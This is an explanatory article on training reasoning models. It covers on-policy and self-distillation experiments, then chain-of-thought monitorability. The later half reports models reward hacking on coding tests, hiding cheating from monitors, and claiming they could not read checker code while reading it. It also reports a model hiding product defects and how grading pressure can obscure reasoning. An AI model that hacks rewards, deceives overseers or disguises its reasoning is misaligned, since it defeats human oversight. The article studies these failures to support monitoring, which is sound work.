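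To test the words of doubt directly, Kim and colleagues also ran GRPO as usual but gave each of the ten words an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in correct rollouts. Responses became shorter and scores fell, as with self-distillation, so suppressing these words is enough to do harm. But scores fell less than under self-distillation, so the ten words don't account for all of the damage. The researchers suggest that their list missed other ways of expressing doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure".

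Instructing the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible helped only a little. It raised the teacher's use of words expressing doubt from 8.8 to 31.4 per response, but the student's scores still dropped substantially.

Self-distillation works in some subjects. On chemistry questions, it beat GRPO with much shorter responses. But the 2,400 questions came from only six types, and the test used the same types. Kim and colleagues therefore varied the number of training problems in mathematics. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. A model seems to need to express doubt when solving unfamiliar problems, but not when solving ones it has trained on.

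### One or two tokens per rollout

Removing nearly all of the teacher scores should ruin the method if their value comes from their number. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, using ordinary teachers that see only the question. The student still wrote full rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens, but a mask left only one or two tokens from each in the loss.

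The researchers compared several ways of choosing the tokens. The table gives results for one random token and for the two tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Each figure is the average accuracy on three competition exams. The GRPO teachers are versions of Qwen3-4B-Base that they had trained for one or five passes through the data. The 30B teacher has 30 billion parameters but uses only part of its network for each token.

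| Student | Teacher | Before | All tokens | One random token | Highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 4B, GRPO, one pass | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 4B, GRPO, five passes | 1.0% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4B, GRPO, one pass | 6.1% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4B, GRPO, five passes | 6.1% | 16.1% | 10.8% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4B-Instruct | 8.7% | 26.1% | 15.1% | 28.3% |
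| Qwen3-8B | 30B-Instruct | 19.3% | 49.6% | 37.1% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30B-Instruct | 19.2% | 47.6% | 32.9% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30B-Instruct | 8.7% | 27.5% | 15.6% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4B-Instruct | 19.3% | 47.5% | 29.9% | 49.3% |

Training on two tokens per rollout, typically about 0.05% of the total, beat training on all the tokens in six pairings, tied in one and lost in two. Training on a single random token always helped, but often gave less than half of the full improvement.

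Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that in every pairing, some sparse version matched or beat full scoring. But they tried six sparse versions, and picking the best one after the test biases the comparison toward sparse scoring. In the second pairing, none of the six reached full scoring's 7.5% on this measure. Many of the gaps are also only a point or two on 90 problems, and the confidence intervals account for randomness in the sampled answers but not for differences between training runs.

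The two chosen tokens have extreme scores. The lowest is often below −16, and a score of −16 means that the teacher assigns the token a probability about nine million times lower than the student does. The highest is often above 3, usually at a point where the student's prediction was uncertain. When the researchers read the selected tokens in one pairing, the highest-scoring ones included digits, ordinary content words and words such as "But" and "Wait". The lowest-scoring ones were mostly correct tokens that the teacher would have written differently, such as a piece of formatting, and only a few were mathematical errors.

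So the method doesn't work mainly by marking mistakes. It also doesn't work simply by making the student more like its teacher. In the last pairing, training on only the highest-scoring token gave 48.1%, slightly better than full scoring and better than the teacher's own 46.8%. Yet it raised the divergence between student and teacher from 0.27 to 1.12, while full scoring lowered it to 0.18.

One possible explanation is that most scores in a rollout are wasted. Once the student has written 11, every later token depends on that mistake. If training then stops the student from writing 11, it may never see those contexts again, and learning from the scores on those later tokens will have been no use.

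The method saves less compute than one might expect from the 0.05% figure. The student still has to write just as many tokens, which takes most of the compute, and the teacher still has to score every token to find the extremes, as the reference model does for Rho-1. The main practical benefit is that training needs less memory.

The result also has less support outside Qwen3. It carried over to programming, but with Llama models only two of the six sparse versions matched full scoring, and the version with the highest and lowest tokens didn't help. With Gemma and Mistral models, even full scoring failed to improve the student. Sparse training also improved a model with PPO, though less efficiently than with a teacher. PPO uses a second network to give each token its own advantage. Sparse training did nothing in early tests with GRPO, which gives every token in a rollout the same advantage.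 Training on a few tokens seems to require a scorer that can give different tokens different scores.

### When the teacher and the answer check disagree

Teacher scores cover every token but don't measure correctness, so developers often add them to the score from an answer check, which measures only whether the final answer is correct. However, the two scores can push the same token's probability in opposite directions.

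Suppose a correct rollout has an advantage of +1, and it contains a "wait" that the student gave a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives 0.02. The teacher's score is ln 0.1, or −2.3. The combined weight is:

1 − 2.3 = −1.3

Training now makes the "wait" less likely, even though it was part of a correct answer and may have prevented a mistake. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this as unlearning a behaviour that was rewarded. In a wrong rollout, the teacher's scores may instead reinforce tokens that the outcome reward discourages. If every rollout in the group is right, all the advantages are zero and the teacher's scores are the only training signal left.

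Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, measured how often this happens in small models whose teacher had seen the answer. They compared the directions in which the two signals would move the parameters at each token, and found that they conflicted at about 40% of tokens. In a closer look at 8,492 tokens from correct rollouts, leaving out near-zero cases, the signals clearly conflicted at 29% and clearly agreed at 10%.

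After one combined update, the clearly conflicting tokens became slightly less likely on average. An update with either signal alone made them slightly more likely, so cancellation between the two signals can't fully explain the decrease.

The reward signal is also much stronger than the teacher's. Across 12 combinations of model and task, its gradient was on average 1,400 to 12,700 times as large, so adding the two with ordinary weights almost erases the teacher's influence. At a ratio of 5,000, giving them equal influence means giving the reward only 0.02% of the total weight, which nearly removes the reward signal. A method that balanced the two automatically cut the reward's weight in this way and earned less reward in training than GRPO alone.

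In 500-step runs on school arithmetic, the combined training collapsed in all three models that Jiang and colleagues tested. GRPO without a teacher collapsed too, so conflict between the two signals can't be the only cause. Their method rescales both signals and reduces the teacher's weight where the two disagree. It remained stable, with a final reward of 0.87 for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with almost zero for the other methods.

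Other methods decide whether to trust the teacher on a whole rollout or question. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) discards a correct rollout if the teacher's average score for it is negative, and a wrong one if the average is positive. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) first checks whether the teacher is reliable on a given question, then uses either the teacher's scores or the outcome reward. These methods judge the teacher against the answer check, and *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for doing so. A small step towards the teacher always improves agreement with it, but it improves the expected reward only if the teacher tends to prefer the tokens that lead the student to success.

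### The number of scores or the scorer's knowledge

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest evidence on what information a scorer should have. They trained the same student, Qwen3-1.7B, with different teachers. Each teacher scored every token of the student's rollouts, which were up to 4,096 tokens long. The table gives average accuracy on three competition exams, where the student could write up to 38,912 tokens.

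| Teacher | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, seeing only the question | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, seeing the solution too | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student, seeing the solution too | 30.8% |

Giving the larger teacher the solution as well as the question turned a small gain into a small loss. It also changed the teacher's scores from positive to negative on words such as "wait" where the student corrected itself. Giving a teacher only the final answer did less damage than giving it a full solution.

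The harm depended on how long the student could think. In tests with a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, self-distilled models did as well as before or better, because they finished sooner. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, they no longer benefited from the additional tokens. An evaluation with a short limit could therefore have made the training look successful.

A teacher can also use a solution to reach the answer and still miss errors in the student's work. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) selected problems that Qwen3-8B had failed to solve in 12 attempts. The model solved none of them without the solution and 58.6% with it. But when they asked Qwen3 models of three sizes whether a partial answer containing an error was correct so far, the models caught at most 25.5% of the errors, even with the solution.

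In the same study, the largest lasting gains came when teachers used Qwen3's thinking mode and students didn't. The teachers didn't need to see the solution. When the teacher saw only the problem, the 4-billion-parameter student ended 15.2 points ahead and the 8-billion-parameter student ended 8.6 points ahead. The smallest student's 1.4-point lead could be due to chance.

A solution is also only one of many possible ways to solve a problem. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) reports that replacing one valid solution with another can change the teacher's probabilities substantially, even when the question and the student's text stay the same. A student may therefore lose reward for using a different correct method. Averaging the teacher's probabilities over several partial views of the solution reduces this effect and improves results.

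What the teacher knows appears to matter more than how many of its scores are used. In the nine Qwen3 pairings, discarding more than 99.8% of the scores but keeping the highest and lowest changed final accuracy by between −1.7 and +3.8 points, and the student always ended above its starting point. Giving the teacher the solution could make the student worse than before training. The most useful teacher was one that reasoned better than the student from the same information.

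None of these experiments varied both factors at once. Sparse scoring might not protect a student from a teacher that has seen the solution. If the lowest-scoring token in each rollout tended to be "wait", training on that token alone could concentrate the damage.

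## Leaving reasoning ungraded so that people can read it

Step graders and teacher scores both change what a model writes while it thinks. Some safety researchers want developers to leave that text ungraded, even where grading it would improve accuracy, so that people can use it to oversee the model. If no reward depends on the content of the reasoning, the model has less incentive to write reasoning that only looks good.

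### The argument for not grading

Korbak and colleagues, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and about a dozen other organizations, set out the argument in 2025. It has four steps:

1. On a hard enough task, a transformer has to put intermediate results into its chain of thought and read them back.
2. Pretraining on human text gives the model a strong habit of writing ordinary language, so people can usually understand these results.
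3. If the reward depends only on the answer, training changes the reasoning only through its effect on the answer. The model gains nothing by leaving out a plan to cheat or adding a reassuring remark.
4. A monitor, usually another language model, can therefore read the reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and the developer can block or review the action.

Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flawed test. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that monitors given the chain of thought do better than monitors given only a model's actions, and that longer chains are usually easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares ungraded reasoning to a person's private thoughts, which no one punishes.

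The first step applies only to tasks that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. On easier tasks, a monitor depends on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning anyway, and training could remove that tendency without making the model less capable. GPT-6 Astra's silent reasoning suggests that the range of these easier tasks is growing.

The third step removes a reason for the model to disguise its reasoning but doesn't encourage it to keep the reasoning readable. R1-Zero mixed languages when trained with an outcome reward, and Korbak and colleagues warn that much more training of this kind could make the reasoning even less like ordinary English. Outcome training can also make reasoning easier to monitor early in training, according to *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, but this depends strongly on the training data.

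Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher and forecaster, had been urging developers to protect the chain of thought since 2023. He expected them to apply human feedback to everything a model wrote, which would leave it no private scratchpad. He proposed using two models, one to reason and another to read the reasoning and write the reply, with the grader seeing only the reply.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that penalizing a model for bad thoughts can hide the thoughts without ending the bad behavior.

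### Which grades do harm

In other experiments, grading the reasoning did not make it less readable. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer an explanation in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* (2026). They split the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the text of the reasoning, then ask whether the same reasoning can score well on both.

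| Relation between the two rewards | Example of a reward on the reasoning | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict: text that scores well can't describe the computation the output needs | A length limit too tight to write the steps out clearly | Worse |
| Orthogonal: some text can score well and still describe the computation | A reward for writing in capitals | None |
| Aligned: text that scores well makes the model do useful computation | A reward for sound steps | Better |

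They tested this by having the model track a series of coin flips in one task and put a hidden flaw into code in another. Monitoring became much less effective under conflicting rewards but stayed effective under the others. In the coin task, a conflicting length penalty led the model to use abbreviations that a reader could not interpret with certainty.

Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to satisfy. This may explain why no hiding appeared in some earlier experiments that applied pressure to the reasoning. The pressure may have been too weak or too brief.

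By this test, R1's reward for keeping to one language should do little harm, because a model can describe a plan to cheat in consistent English. But developers can apply the framework correctly only if they know which computation the output reward favors. A developer who doesn't realize that a coding test rewards cheating would wrongly classify a penalty on talk of cheating as harmless. The framework also assumes that the reasoning starts out transparent and that the important computation happens in the text.

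Kokotajlo made a similar distinction, suggesting that grading only the process or only the outcome is fairly safe and that the danger comes from mixing them. Korbak and colleagues allow an exception: they think a developer might reasonably grade the process if doing so greatly improved a model's alignment and made the model only slightly harder to monitor.

### Anthropic's accidental gradings

Two companies have graded reasoning by accident. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward calculation in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It occurred in three kinds of training task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and math problems.

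This was not the first such incident, as the AI safety organization Redwood Research points out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) A separate error had let graders see the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of the earlier Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to prevent this.

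Redwood can only guess at the cause. It suspects that many groups built training tasks in parallel and that no one had the job of checking what each grader could see. Reading the exact grader input for 100 random episodes would probably have exposed the larger error. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance of missing all of them is:

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002

At least 99% of the time, the same check would have missed the error that affected less than 0.01% of samples. For such cases, Redwood suggests an automatic test that alters the reasoning, leaves the rest of the episode unchanged and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that setting up a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

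The exposure's effect on the models is less clear. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, and that training is largely responsible. But he doesn't think the accidental exposure is the main cause. Anthropic's models don't sharply separate thinking from replying, and they sometimes think in the reply, which graders are supposed to see.

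Comparing two companies' models can't settle this, because the models differ in many other ways. The error affected only some kinds of task, so one reader of Redwood's post suggested checking whether a model's control over its chain of thought differs between those tasks and software engineering. That comparison would be more useful, but it would miss any habit that had spread from one kind of task to the others.

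Redwood worries less about the accidents' direct effects than about the weak procedures they suggest. The safety case in Anthropic's risk report relied little on readable reasoning.

### OpenAI's accidental gradings

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had also received the reasoning. It had built a system to detect such errors automatically and had run it over past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts.

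OpenAI had shown a draft of its findings to Redwood, which published its assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026). The review describes three kinds of evidence:

- **The grader's scores.** OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly.
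- **The trained models.** The monitorability score from *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- **Separate experiments.** OpenAI graded reasoning in other training runs to see how much it took to change the text. All but one of these runs had more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties that OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

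Redwood says this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining concern is that the comparison could easily miss small effects. Two graders with different prompts might disagree on 3% of rollouts, which could hide an effect on 1% of them.

Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader marked down only those. The share of all rollouts would be:

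0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

(The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Even this small fraction could amount to many tokens. Redwood guesses that the whole training run may have involved ten trillion, in which case about 150 million would be in rollouts that carried this signal. The model might learn never to mention such goals while its monitorability score stayed the same. OpenAI's staff told Redwood they thought this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

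Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similarly worrying things. Even if it did, Redwood expects that the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. But people would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals, and later models trained on its output might also learn not to mention such things.

The evidence is also less reassuring to readers who don't trust OpenAI. Redwood finds the case reasonable if OpenAI reported its evidence fairly, but not convincing to a reader who suspects that OpenAI published selectively. Before publication, OpenAI did add information that answered Redwood's most important questions.

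The review also warns companies and activists against focusing too much on accidents like these, because other influences on the reasoning may be larger, such as fine-tuning on text from earlier models and the ordinary reward for the answer. Pachocki and colleagues found that both model-generated data and reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

### When a reward for the answer changes the reasoning

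Grading only a model's answers can still change its reasoning, because the same network writes both. The case for ungraded reasoning assumes that this doesn't happen. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, a 2025 research note, calls the effect feedback spillover and describes two ways it can happen.

One is through shared parameters. A model that learns to avoid a subject in its answers may learn to avoid it everywhere.

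The other is through the reward. Suppose a model's explanation mentions a forbidden word 80% of the time when the reasoning contains it and 20% when it doesn't. The grader sees only the explanation, but it penalizes rollouts four times as often when their reasoning contains the word. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training makes the word less likely in the reasoning too.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on small puzzles to test whether penalizing a model's output also changes its reasoning. In one puzzle, the model read which objects set off a detector and had to work out whether a new object would. It reasoned, answered and added a short explanation. The researchers penalized the word "detector" only in the explanation, but in some runs the word disappeared from the reasoning too.

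This result is less alarming than it sounds, because a model can write "the machine" instead and still be clear. In a second puzzle, which was closer to real misconduct, the model had to submit an answer to a checking program, but the researchers had altered the expected answer so that no honest solution could pass. The model could succeed only by reading the answer in the program's code or changing the program.

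When the researchers penalized the phrase "ground truth" in the model's messages, it almost vanished from the reasoning. The model still read the answer from a variable with that name and passed just as often. The researchers then replaced the phrase penalty with a language model judge that penalized messages about reading the code. The judge never saw the reasoning, but the reasoning also came to mention reading the code less. In most of these rollouts, the model said in its messages that it couldn't read the code, yet read it in the same turn.

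The judge's penalty lowered the pass rate by 11 points, which suggests that hiding the cheating hurt performance. The drop may shrink with more training, since a run four times as long passed 87% of the time, compared with an average of 82.6% for the shorter runs. The researchers also reported that the word penalties were the first things they tried. The experiments used toy tasks and a small model, so they don't show how strong spillover is in a large training run where most rewards are unrelated to concealment.

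The note includes a partial test of Kokotajlo's proposal on the detector puzzle, in which one model wrote the reasoning and another wrote the answer. The word sometimes stayed in the reasoning, but results varied a lot between runs. With separate models, the reasoning and the answer no longer share parameters, but training still makes reasoning more likely if it leads to a better-rewarded answer, so the split should be only a partial remedy. One reader suggested giving reasoning and answers separate vocabularies, which has the same limitation.

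Spillover also weakens the protection DeepSeek sought by showing R1's helpfulness grader only the final reply. Korbak and colleagues describe even less direct ways that training can shape the reasoning. If human raters see the reasoning, it may affect their ratings of the answer, and a reward model trained on those ratings can reproduce that effect. If developers use a monitor to find and fix flawed training tasks, cheating that the monitor misses is more likely to persist in the next run.

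### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Leaving reasoning ungraded may not be enough to keep it readable if ordinary training can damage it anyway. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate training stage that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the output. This stage uses no monitor or human labels. Bakker and Anwar (2026) explain in a forum post of the same title that the model therefore doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

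The model writes several responses to a prompt, each with its own reasoning. For each response, the software calculates:

reward = [ln(probability of the output after its own reasoning) − ln(average probability of that output after each response's reasoning)] / number of tokens in the output

Suppose the model can either write a general program or cheat by copying the expected test results into the code. Of four chains of thought, two contain a plan to cheat and two contain a plan for a general solution. The probability of a cheating program is 0.9 after a plan to cheat and 0.1 after a plan for a general solution, so the average is 0.5. If we treat the program as one token, a chain that contains a plan to cheat and leads to a cheating program gets a reward of ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If all four chains are vague and the probability of cheating after each is 0.5, the reward is zero.

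A model could also earn this reward by using a private code in which an innocent phrase meant "cheat". To discourage this, a second term penalizes the model when a given chain of thought leads to different outputs than it did before training. Loss masks apply the reward only to the reasoning tokens and the penalty only to the output tokens. The method also caps the reward for chains that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones.

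In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues applied this to a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide the cheating from a monitor. They compared the resulting model with one rewarded simply for longer reasoning.

| Measure | Before | Rewarded for informative reasoning | Rewarded for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
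| Programs that solve the problem | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheating. But the share of all programs with undetected cheating fell from about 85% to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less, rather than because it reasoned more openly when it cheated. It more often wrote the kind of chain of thought that had already led to correct programs before the training.

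The next model was a customer-service assistant that had learned to hide product defects and to disguise its reasoning about them. It had learned this from documents describing monitoring, without any reward on its reasoning. After the new training, it denied defects in 24.5% of the relevant conversations instead of 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials instead of 39.5%.

The gains were smaller where a length penalty had caused the damage. A judge rated the reasoning of a 120-billion-parameter model from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. On graduate-level science questions, compression had lowered the average from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the token savings. It recovered only 42% of the loss on a broad exam and 24% on competition mathematics. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which says the training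 restores most or all of what a model has lost. Rewarding length alone was competitive with the new training in these tests.

The method also helped models that no one had deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor reading partial reasoning got better at predicting whether the response would be unsafe. On one set, its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, even though the reasoning became shorter. Tests of whether the reasoning influenced the answer gave less clear results. The share of reasoning chains with at least one influential passage usually rose by a few points, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

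Anwar and colleagues removed early statements of the answer from the reasoning, since these alone might make a model seem more monitorable. The scores hardly changed.

The formula gives almost no reward when a model produces nearly the same output every time, because no chain of thought can make that output much easier to predict. A model that always told the same lie would therefore get almost no reward for admitting it. The training needs some variety in the model's behavior, which the two deceptive models in these experiments had.

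The reward also measures how well the model itself can predict the output from the reasoning, so reasoning can score well without being clear to a person. The penalty discourages the model from using a private code but can't rule one out.

Anwar and colleagues have not yet shown whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion, especially as models learn to do more without writing anything. They cite Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model that generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. Their method might strengthen the habit of writing out reasoning, but they leave testing this to future work.
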